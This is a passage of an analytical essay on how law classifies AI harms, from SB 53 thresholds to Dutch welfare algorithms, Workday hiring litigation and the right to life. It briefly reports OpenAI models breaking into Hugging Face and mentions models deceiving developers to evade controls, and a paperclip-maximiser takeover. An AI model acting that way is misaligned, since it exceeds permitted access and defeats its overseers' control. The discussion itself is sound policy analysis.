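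Small harms in large numbers are a more serious gap. Imagine a hiring tool that wrongly rejects a million applicants over several years and costs each of them $2,000 in wages. The total is $2 billion, twice the property threshold, but the tool would still fall outside the definition:

- A million separate rejections are not a single incident.
- Unfair hiring is not on the list of dangerous conduct.
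- A screening program probably needed far less computing power than a frontier model.
- A court might not treat wages that someone never received as lost property.

Lowering the threshold from 50 people to five would change none of this.

The definition also does not reliably cover deaths that happen one at a time. If a frontier chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in a year, the total would be four times the threshold, but each death would probably count as a separate incident. Conversations that encourage despair do not fit easily into any of the three kinds of conduct either.

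These omissions are partly deliberate. California's legislature said it wanted to address the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and other laws deal with discrimination at work. The definition is not a general measure of how much a harm matters.

The law can miss warnings of catastrophe too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was no sign that anyone had been physically hurt, so the incident did not meet the tests that depend on death or injury. Another test covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. Lawyers could argue about whether a test of hacking skill is that kind of evaluation. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to toughen it after the break-in.

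California requires a yearly review of how it defines a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not of how it defines catastrophic risk.

### Harms that add up

The words "single incident" also exclude damage that builds up slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, one abrupt event destroys humanity's prospects. In the standard example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips takes over computers, factories and power supplies to make more, and each gain makes it harder to stop. On the accumulative route, many AI systems do limited damage to different parts of society over the years, until society is so fragile that a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

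Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a story set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Public distrust of official information hampers efforts to restore order, and governments are too busy with domestic crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

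The argument has four causal steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. AI systems do local damage. This is well documented, as the records of discrimination and privacy loss show.
2. Damage in one part of society spreads to others. Kasirzadeh cites research on power failures that cascade through electrical grids and trading errors that set off automated responses in markets. Researchers can trace those links because they are physical or electronic and the failures happen quickly. It is much harder to trace how a decade of fake news might weaken a banking system.
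3. Damage builds up faster than people repair it. Imagine that AI removes five units of a society's resilience each year. If repairs restore six, nothing accumulates. If they restore four, the society gets weaker by one unit every year. Nobody has measured either rate, or even agreed on the unit. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way and calls for simulations that could test the idea.
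4. A shock turns this weakness into permanent collapse. This is the least supported step. Earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. She points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they are irreversible.

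The story has another weakness as a test of the theory. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the trigger in her story is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents. Such an attack would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society, so the story does not show how much of the collapse comes from the earlier damage.

She sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one. That is fair up to a point, since the decisive route also depends on steps that nobody has observed. She also mentions a weaker version, in which accumulated damage leads to a catastrophe but not an existential one. This version is easier to defend because the collapse need not be permanent.

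The theory suggests also checking whether each harm classed as everyday weakens something people would need in an emergency, such as reliable news, working courts or a secure power supply. Surveillance that frightens journalists into silence does, because people then learn about other failures later or not at all, but one firm's biased hiring tool probably does not. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. For the decisive route, she favours central controls modelled on those for nuclear weapons.

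### Facebook and the Rohingya

In Myanmar, an everyday system became involved in mass violence. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported that it considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative.

The mission found that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to spread hatred, in a country where most users treated it as the whole internet. It called the company's response slow and ineffective. But it did not measure how much violence the posts had caused, and it asked for this to be examined independently and thoroughly.

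In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International examined Facebook's ranking systems, the software that decides which posts each user sees. Drawing partly on leaked company documents, it concluded that algorithms designed to keep users engaged had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya, and that the company, by then called Meta, had substantially contributed to the abuses. Facebook had acknowledged in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

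The army planned and carried out the killings, and official discrimination against the Rohingya began decades before Facebook existed. There is good evidence that the platform spread and promoted hatred, but no reliable way to estimate how many additional deaths it caused. The case supports the first two steps of Kasirzadeh's argument, and perhaps the third, within one country, but it provides no evidence about whether humanity could fail to recover.

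An assessor who examined the ranking software in 2014 would have seen many minor harms, each from a post that pushed someone a little further towards hatred. The extra check would have helped, because the country had few other sources of news and a minority without protection. The American definitions would not have helped even in 2017, because the software was nothing like a frontier model and the violence was not a single incident.

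### Whether to draw a boundary at all

If harms can move between the everyday and catastrophic categories like this, perhaps researchers should stop separating the two. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for this in the field of AI safety. They would count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety, so work on bias and privacy would belong to the field as fully as work on bioterrorism or loss of control. They contrast this with a common view that the field is mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems.

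They want a definition to explain why the projects in a field belong together and to help reduce harm. On the first point, they note that everyday and catastrophic harms share some causes and research methods. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. Researchers who study a model's internal workings, or its resistance to hostile users, can apply their methods to either problem. Some catastrophic risks are also larger versions of familiar ones. For example, a permanent loss of democracy could grow out of the political manipulation that researchers already study.

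Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about who gets funding and who advises governments. Two teams could run similar experiments on a current model, and only the team that described its results as a lesson about future systems would count as doing safety research. Companies could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on present harms. They recommend that ethics and safety researchers publish in the same places, and that AI companies stop keeping separate teams for the two.

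Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, in reply to the worry that it would lose priority altogether. It would still get priority if it is the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect that it is not.

This reply assumes that people can compare the merits. Reviewers can see within a year whether a project has reduced wrongful rejections by a hiring tool, but they may never know whether a project has lowered the chance of an engineered pandemic, because success means that no pandemic happens. Reviewers who reward demonstrated results will tend to choose the hiring project even when the pandemic project is worth more.

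The best reason to keep a boundary, though, is that some harms can't be undone. Employers and regulators can learn by trial and error how to fix biased hiring software, though this is unfair to the people harmed by the early mistakes. Precautions against an irreversible harm have to come before it happens, so they have to rest on weaker evidence. This is a reason to give irreversible harms, including those that build up slowly, their own procedures and some protected funding.

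Researchers who study everyday harms and those who study catastrophic ones need not be kept apart. A funder could reserve part of its budget for irreversible harms and still follow most of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice, with both kinds of expert on the same panel.

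## Bringing discrimination and privacy loss under human rights law

After classing a harm as everyday, an assessor must name the right at stake, the people who hold it and the body that must protect it. This is easiest for discrimination and loss of privacy, because binding treaties protect people from both and courts have applied those treaties for decades. The human rights organisation ICAAD and the law firm King & Wood Mallesons have published a table that matches ten rights to particular AI harms.

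Arnfinn Bårdsen, a judge at the European Court of Human Rights, wrote in 2025 that none of the court's key judgments on technology had so far concerned AI as such (*AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights*, Verfassungsblog). He expects the court to proceed case by case, after national governments have made their own rules. Most of the detail on how human rights law applies to AI therefore comes from national courts and regulators, and some of the best-documented cases are Dutch.

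### The questions a court asks

A court hearing a complaint about a qualified right asks which right is at stake, whether the state interfered with it, and whether the interference was justified.

In privacy cases it is often obvious that a right applies and that the state has interfered with it. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence, and the European Court of Human Rights has extended it to personal data. A ministry that combines someone's tax and housing records interferes with their privacy even if it finds nothing. Most of the argument is about whether the interference is justified, which depends on its legal basis, aim and proportionality. People must be able to find the law and foresee how it could affect them. The aim must be one that Article 8 lists, such as public safety, the prevention of crime or the country's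 economic well-being. To decide whether an interference is proportionate, or in the convention's words "necessary in a democratic society", the court weighs the aim against the seriousness of the intrusion and looks for safeguards against abuse.

Discrimination cases depend on a comparison. Direct discrimination means treating one person worse than another in a similar position because of a characteristic such as sex or nationality. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when, without a good enough reason, the rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A hiring program that deducts points for being over 40 discriminates directly. One that deducts points for gaps in employment may discriminate indirectly against women, who more often take time off to raise children.

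The employer could defend the second program by showing that it served a legitimate aim and that no fairer method would have worked as well. The wording of this defence varies by country. New Zealand's Human Rights Act, as quoted by Strydom (2026) in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, forbids a practice that looks neutral but has a discriminatory effect unless the person responsible "establishes good reason for it".

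The concept of indirect discrimination is well suited to AI because victims do not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Developers usually remove sex and ethnicity from a model's data, but the model may still rely on proxies (other facts that correlate with them, such as a postcode). Victims can also use statistics as evidence. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court considered figures showing that Roma children ended up in special schools far more often than other children, and held that the government had to justify the difference.

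### The SyRI judgment

SyRI was a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. Public bodies pooled their records, usually on the residents of one neighbourhood, and the system checked them against risk indicators, such as two benefit claimants who had registered at different addresses but seemed to live together. Each indicator added points to a person's score, and rarer indicators added more. If the score passed a preset cut-off, analysts at a government inspectorate reviewed the case and could issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating. The report could stay on file for two years and the police could ask for it, but no law required anyone to tell the person about it.

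Several civil society groups and two writers sued the state. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled in the groups' favour on 5 February.

The state accepted that SyRI interfered with the right to privacy, but the two sides disagreed about how serious the interference was. The claimants described a dragnet that used self-learning software, while the state described a simple decision tree. The court could not verify the state's account because the state kept the risk model secret to stop people from adapting their behaviour to it. The judges assumed that SyRI did not yet use self-learning software but noted that the law allowed it.

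On justification, the court did not decide whether the legal basis was clear enough, because it had found a more obvious defect. It accepted the aim of combating fraud. By the state's uncontested figures, social security fraud amounted to €153 million and welfare fraud to between €500 million and €1 billion. The claimants objected that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing, but the court held that European case law did not require the state to prove in advance that the system would work.

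SyRI failed on proportionality. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. Each public body decided for itself whether a project needed its records, and no independent body reviewed the combination of records beforehand. Above all, nobody outside the government could check the indicators, the model or how officials had validated it, so a person named in a risk report had no real way to contest it.

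The court did not find that SyRI discriminated. The state had used it only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would make biased links based on poverty or an immigrant background. Because the model was secret, they could not tell whether the state had dealt with that risk, and they counted this against the state as a failure to protect privacy.

The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect on the successful groups and the people whose interests they represented. It ordered the state to pay €3,250.51 in costs but refused to make it disclose its models or destroy the data. The state did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants, and Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019. The judgment lists five SyRI projects since 2015 but does not establish that the system wrongly accused any particular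 person.

### The childcare benefits scandal

In the childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, the victims are known. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a separate model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Parents they suspected of fraud, or who had made a small mistake such as leaving out a signature, often had to repay everything they had received. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. The government first estimated that it had wronged about 26,000 parents and has since recognised more.

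This was closer to direct discrimination, since nationality itself raised the score. The European Court has held since *Gaygusuz v. Austria* (1996) that a state needs very weighty reasons to treat people differently purely because of nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. Such fines go to the treasury, so the parents received none of the money. Their compensation came from a political decision. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a damning parliamentary inquiry, and the state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000.

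The model helped to choose which parents officials checked, but the financial ruin came from the rule that a small error could cost a family its whole benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld that rule until October 2019. If the tax authority had removed nationality from the model and changed nothing else, it would still have ruined families, but a different mix of them. An assessor who looks only at the software will miss this. To identify which right is at stake, the assessor has to examine the whole procedure, including what happens to people after the software flags them.

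### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The city of Amsterdam tried to avoid both failures with Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city published information about the model, tested it for bias, gave its code to journalists, and ran the journalists' tests on city data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results.

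Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, and none of them was sex, nationality or ethnicity. It learned from past investigations, in which caseworkers had judged whether an application deserved a closer look. The city admitted that those judgements were partly subjective. When Smart Check flagged an application, investigators could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, though the flag did not stop anyone's payments.

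Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model, using four common measures of fairness.

| Measure | What it shows | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
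| False positive rate | Share of people with sound applications whom the model flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but it was unfair to Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

The conflict comes from arithmetic. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 600 faulty applications in the first and 400 in the second. In both groups, a model catches 80 percent of the faulty applications and wrongly flags 20 percent of the sound ones. In the first group it flags 480 people rightly and 80 wrongly, so 14 percent of its flags are mistakes. In the second it flags 320 rightly and 120 wrongly, so 27 percent are mistakes. The groups therefore have equal false positive rates but different false discovery rates. As long as the groups differ in their share of faulty applications,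 a model can equalise all four measures only if it never flags a sound application. Even a model that made no mistakes would fail statistical parity, because it would flag 600 people in the first group and 400 in the second. A more accurate model could still reduce several kinds of bias at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing one kind always increases another.

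The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It changed how much weight past cases had in training, for example by giving less weight to faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more to their sound ones. These people had been almost twice as likely as those with Western nationalities to be flagged wrongly, and at first the gap nearly disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

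From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all new applications, with real consequences for applicants. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22 percent more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. The city shelved it that November.

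No human rights treaty specifies which measure to use, but Prabhakaran and colleagues offer a useful way to approach the choice. They argue that human rights move the discussion from biased machines to who is harmed, how, and what would help. They cite a survey of 146 papers on bias in language software, which found little discussion of why the bias was harmful or to whom.

In Amsterdam, the person with the clearest complaint is an applicant who was investigated even though her application was sound. She would want to know how her risk of investigation compared with that of other people with sound applications. The false positive rate measures that risk, and under the first model it was 70 percent higher for non-Dutch applicants. The city's chosen measure showed a gap of only about 30 percent because it divides by the whole group, including people whose applications did have problems. Starting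 from the person harmed is therefore a reason to prefer the false positive rate, but it does not settle every conflict. Parents and migrants are both rights-holders, and one adjustment helped one of these groups but hurt the other.

Some critics thought the city should not have built the model at all. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) contrasts two views. Paul de Koning, who worked on the project, saw progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, saw a risk to people's rights that no technical adjustment could remove. The pilot's results favour de Zwart's view on this particular model. A measure has to be suitable for its aim to be proportionate, and a system that investigates more people without finding faults more reliably would struggle to pass that test, even if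 it spread its mistakes evenly.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Job applicants with a claim against a private company have to rely on national law, which in the United States means civil rights statutes. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, used them to sue the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

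The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let Mobley continue with a claim of disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. According to her order in *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), such a claim requires the applicants to show a significant disparity against a protected group, identify the practice responsible, and prove that the practice caused the disparity.

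Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions. According to Strydom, the court responded in 2024 by distinguishing Workday's tools from a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software is not responsible. But Workday's tools allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others, which employers traditionally do themselves, so the company could be liable as the employers' agent.

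In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. In 2026 she ruled that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants (HR Dive) and refused Workday an early appeal (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). She also let a disability claim based on proxies such as medical leave go ahead (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

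The applicants now want a full class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

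The applicants' main difficulty is getting evidence. The court refused to make Workday hand over data on applicants, because the data belongs to Workday's customers, the employers, and Workday cannot freely access it. The court also held that Workday's bias tests of one tool were confidential legal work. Workday now points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, which was missing from the data they obtained.

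Workday also argues that the applicants were rejected or ignored both by the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and by nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for either side, because most applications fail anyway. According to figures the applicants cite, Workday's system handled 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Only a comparison of rejection rates by age could show whether the tools made a difference.

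The applicants also have less federal help than they might once have had. In April 2025 President Trump told the main federal agencies that enforce civil rights law to stop using the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private applicants can still rely on the theory in court.

### Unknown victims and shared harms

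The two writers who sued over SyRI had a similar problem. The Hague court dismissed their claims because they could not show that the system had processed their data. The government had no duty to tell them whether it had, so the secrecy that made SyRI unlawful also helped to defeat their claims. Only the organisations could continue, because Dutch law let them sue in the general interest. Someone who complains about a harm that has not yet happened would find it even harder to show a personal stake.

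Public disclosure only partly solves the problem. Amsterdam described Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, where residents can learn that a system exists but not whether it has flagged them. Writing to each person flagged would do more, and a welfare office already has their addresses. Courts can also require whoever holds the evidence to explain it. The Hague court in effect did this when it counted the state's secrecy against the state, and the approach deserves wider use. In the Workday case, however, the applicants still have to prove a disparity.

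Harms to whole groups raise another problem. The SyRI claimants argued that singling out poor neighbourhoods stigmatised everyone who lived there, including people with no risk report. An individual resident would struggle to prove a loss from this. The court found the two writers' interest too general. It also refused the organisations' request to order the data destroyed, because that depended too much on individual circumstances. The court could disable the system for everyone the organisations represented without giving any particular person a remedy.

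Prabhakaran and colleagues accept a related criticism, that the language of rights may not capture collective goods or the fair distribution of wealth. They reply that rights cover especially important claims and were never meant to cover all of AI ethics. On this view, even if concentrating fraud checks on poor districts violated no one's rights, a city could still have good reasons not to do it.

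They also value human rights as a way for affected people to take part in decisions about AI. Benefit recipients seem to want more than a chance to complain afterwards. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the prospect of a right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in welfare AI, and the researchers recommended involving vulnerable groups in its design. The parents in the childcare scandal could appeal, but for years the courts upheld the rule that ruined them.

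## Bringing an uncertain catastrophe under the right to life

People who want to bring the risk of an AI catastrophe under human rights law have to argue that a state can violate the right to life before anyone dies, by failing to act against a threat that scientists still dispute. Unlike someone who claims discrimination after losing a job, a benefit or some privacy, they can't point to a loss that has already happened.

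Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make this argument in detail. The three law professors, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, conclude that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's risk to human survival, without any new treaty. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. The right to life obliges a state to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.
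2. This duty covers threats from private companies, threats that no human controls, and threats to people in other countries.
3. The duty can apply before a threat is imminent.
4. If a threat is grave but scientists disagree about whether it is real, the precautionary principle still requires the state to act.
5. AI may pose a threat of this kind to human survival, so states must regulate it.

### From not killing to protecting

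Druzin and colleagues begin with the ban on arbitrary killing. If a government's own AI system wiped out humanity, the government would have violated the ban, because no aim could justify such a loss. But the ban binds only states, and private companies play an outsized role in developing AI. The argument therefore depends on states' positive obligation to protect people from others.

The main authority for bringing an uncertain catastrophe under the right to life is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. The committee's independent experts monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Their general comments do not bind states, but courts often rely on them. In this comment, the committee wrote that states must take reasonable measures against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life from private people and companies, as long as the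 measures do not burden the state disproportionately. It added that a state can violate the right even if the threat never kills anyone.

The European Court of Human Rights gave the clearest account of what such measures involve in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, a 2004 judgment about a rubbish tip in Istanbul. People had built houses near the tip without permission. In May 1991 an expert report warned that the tip had nothing to prevent a methane explosion. The city council did not make the tip safe, and it opposed a district mayor's request that a court close the site temporarily. In April 1993 the methane exploded and 39 people died.

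The judges found that Turkey had violated the right to life. They held that a state must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and must make everyone concerned take practical precautions. They also held that the public has a right to information about the danger. Druzin and colleagues would apply these requirements to AI development. This step of their argument is secure because none of the requirements is specific to rubbish tips.

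### Companies, mudslides and people abroad

The European Court applies the duty to any activity that may endanger life, "whether public or not", according to a summary of the case by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. It therefore makes little difference that private firms set up the leading AI laboratories, whereas the Turkish authorities set up the tip.

The threat can also be natural. The European Court of Human Rights' *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus where people had recorded mudslides every year since 1937, according to the Council of Europe. A mudslide in 1999 damaged the dam that protected the town. Over the next year officials received four warnings to repair the dam or at least post observers in the mountains. They did neither, and in July 2000 another mudslide killed eight people. The court held that Russia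 had violated the right to life.

Druzin and colleagues infer that the duty would also cover an AI system that had escaped human control. This is reasonable, and in one respect AI is an easier case than a mudslide, because the court gives governments less leeway over dangerous activities that people choose to carry out than over natural events.

Harm to people abroad is harder to cover. Druzin and colleagues rely partly on a 2017 advisory opinion on states' environmental duties, which Colombia requested from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The court said that a state can be responsible for significant harm to people abroad if the harm results from activities that began on its territory. General Comment 36 similarly requires states to control activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives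 of people elsewhere. The UN's business principles, however, describe no such general duty. A company that trains a model in California is acting inside the United States, even if the model later helps someone kill people in Kenya.

Not all states and courts accept this reading. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that it "arguably expands" the usual test, from whether a state controls a person abroad to whether it controls the person's enjoyment of the right to life. In April 2024 the European Court rejected a similar expansion in *Duarte Agostinho*, where six young people in Portugal had sued 33 countries over climate change. The court held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them.

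The covenant is especially hard to apply to the two countries that matter most for AI. The United States has ratified it but maintains that it owes duties only to people both on its territory and under its jurisdiction. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It is widely accepted that customary law includes the ban on arbitrary killing, but much less clear that it includes a duty to regulate companies for the benefit of foreigners.

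An older rule between states may help. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, saying that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Under this rule a government could complain on behalf of its people, who would not have to show that they were under the other state's jurisdiction. The government would still have to show that the other state knew of the danger.

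### How close the danger must be

The most awkward precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. After months of worrying incidents that the police knew about, he shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The court said a state violates the right to life if its authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk" to identified individuals and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. The family lost because the judges found no decisive moment at which the police should have known of such a risk.

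English courts treat this as a demanding test. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes an appeal judge, Lord Phillips, who described the required degree of risk as very high. Briggs (2022), in *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens' Lives?*, finds persistent inconsistency in how the European Court and British courts have interpreted the duty. A claim about human extinction would almost certainly fail this test, because nobody can say when extinction would happen and the "identified individuals" would be everyone.

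But *Osman* was about whether the police should have protected one family from one man. The European Court distinguishes such emergency protection from the general duty to have adequate laws and inspections, which applies even without a threat to any particular person. For example, a country needs rules for chemical plants before it knows which plant will leak. Druzin and colleagues ask for regulation, so the general duty suits their claim better.

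A risk can count as "immediate" long before the harm occurs. In the Istanbul case, nearly two years passed between the expert report and the explosion, yet the European Court of Human Rights found that the risk had been real and immediate. The methane was already there and could have exploded at any time. By the same reasoning, a system that nobody has built yet poses no immediate risk, but a model that can help people make a biological weapon could pose one from the day of its release, even if years pass before anyone uses it that way.

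Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about rising seas. The islanders expected their homes to become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years, and the committee considered that danger, which shows that a complaint about the right to life can concern harm well in the future. But the islanders lost on that right because the majority reasoned that 10 to 15 years left Australia time to protect or relocate them, and noted that it was already building sea walls. They won on their rights to home and family life and to their culture.

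A government could defend itself over AI in the same way, by saying it still has time and has already begun to act. The reply would have to be that nobody knows how much time there is. Engineers can forecast the sea level at a given island far better than anyone can forecast what AI systems will be able to do in 2030.

### What the precautionary principle requires

Foreseeability alone may not be enough to cover a threat whose existence is disputed, so Druzin and colleagues add the precautionary principle. Under its best-known wording, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, states must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Robert van Lierop, who represented the Pacific island state of Vanuatu in climate negotiations in 1991, said his country could not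 wait for proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

Lawyers disagree about how much the principle demands. There are three main readings:

- It permits action. A government that restricts a product on uncertain evidence can use the principle to defend itself, for instance when another country claims that the restriction breaks a trade agreement.
- It requires action. A government that ignores plausible signs of serious danger fails in its duty of care.
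- It shifts the burden of proof. A company may not sell a product until it has shown that the product is safe.

Druzin and colleagues' argument depends on the second reading. They find the third, which reverses the burden of proof, logical for AI because developers have most of the information, but they admit that it lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

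Their best authority for a duty to act is a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber said a state sponsoring a mining company must act even when scientific evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 brings precaution into the right to life, but only in its paragraph on the environment, which says states should "pay due regard to the precautionary approach". The committee's members debated how strong that clause should be, and in one drafting session a member named Politi proposed "have due regard for" in place of "take due note of". Even the stronger phrase, which obliges a state to consider precaution, leaves it some freedom over what to do next.

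The Inter-American Court went further in its 2017 opinion, saying that states must act in line with the precautionary principle to protect the right to life, even without scientific certainty. But it too was discussing environmental damage, as were most of the other authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite. Druzin and colleagues reply that the principle was always meant to protect human beings and has already spread to public health. In 2016, for example, the European Union's highest court upheld rules on electronic cigarettes. It said that the authorities had to act once they knew of serious scientific information alleging potential health risks from a relatively new product. An AI model is also a new product with disputed risks. However, the ruling applied EU law, which has explicitly adopted the principle, and does not bind the United States or China.

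*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges in its footnotes that other authorities are less favourable. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. In 2007 the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded that precaution in general international law applied only to the environment. The tribunal's 2011 opinion described only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. Precaution may therefore be binding for pollution, but applying it to AI still relies on an argument by analogy.

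*In Dubio Pro Futura* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Christoph Bublitz and Christoph Winter, suggests that when such uncertainty leaves several equally acceptable legal answers, judges could choose the one that best serves humanity's long-term interests. A judge who found the arguments on AI and precaution evenly balanced would then rule for precaution. No legal system has adopted this rule, and it would not apply if the judge thought the analogy weaker than the objections to it.

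### Two climate rulings

Climate litigation is the closest test of the argument, because it also concerns a danger that is global, gradual and largely in the future. In April 2024 the European Court decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a case brought against Switzerland by four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 others. They argued that heatwaves threatened older women in particular and that the Swiss government was doing too little about emissions.

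The court rejected the four women's own complaints. It said that an individual counts as a victim of climate change only if they are intensely exposed to its effects and have a pressing need for protection. It set this bar high because otherwise almost anyone could sue. But it allowed the association to bring its complaint. An association can do so if it was lawfully set up, exists to defend people's rights in this area, and represents people who face specific threats to their lives, health or well-being.

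The association won. The judges decided the case under the right to private and family life and did not rule on whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life, but they said the two rights impose largely similar duties. They also said that a "real and imminent" risk to life in a climate case means a threat that is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and reasonably close in place and time.

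People worried about AI could form an association that met the formal conditions, but it would struggle to show specific threats to its members, who would face the same danger as everyone else. The judges also stressed that they were making special rules for climate change, in part because the science was so strong. They relied heavily on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The UN's scientific panel on AI is far younger, and there is no comparable consensus on existential risk from AI.

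The International Court of Justice gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025, after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The court said that every state has a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, whichever treaties it has joined, and that a state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies. It described the standard of care as stringent because the threat is grave. It also treated precaution as a guide to how states should interpret and carry out their duties.

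The opinion, issued after Druzin and colleagues' article appeared, helps their argument by confirming that customary law can require a state to regulate companies whose activities harm people abroad, and that precaution is relevant to what counts as due care. It does not extend either point beyond the environment. Advisory opinions are also not binding, though governments and national courts take them seriously.

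### What a government could foresee in 2026

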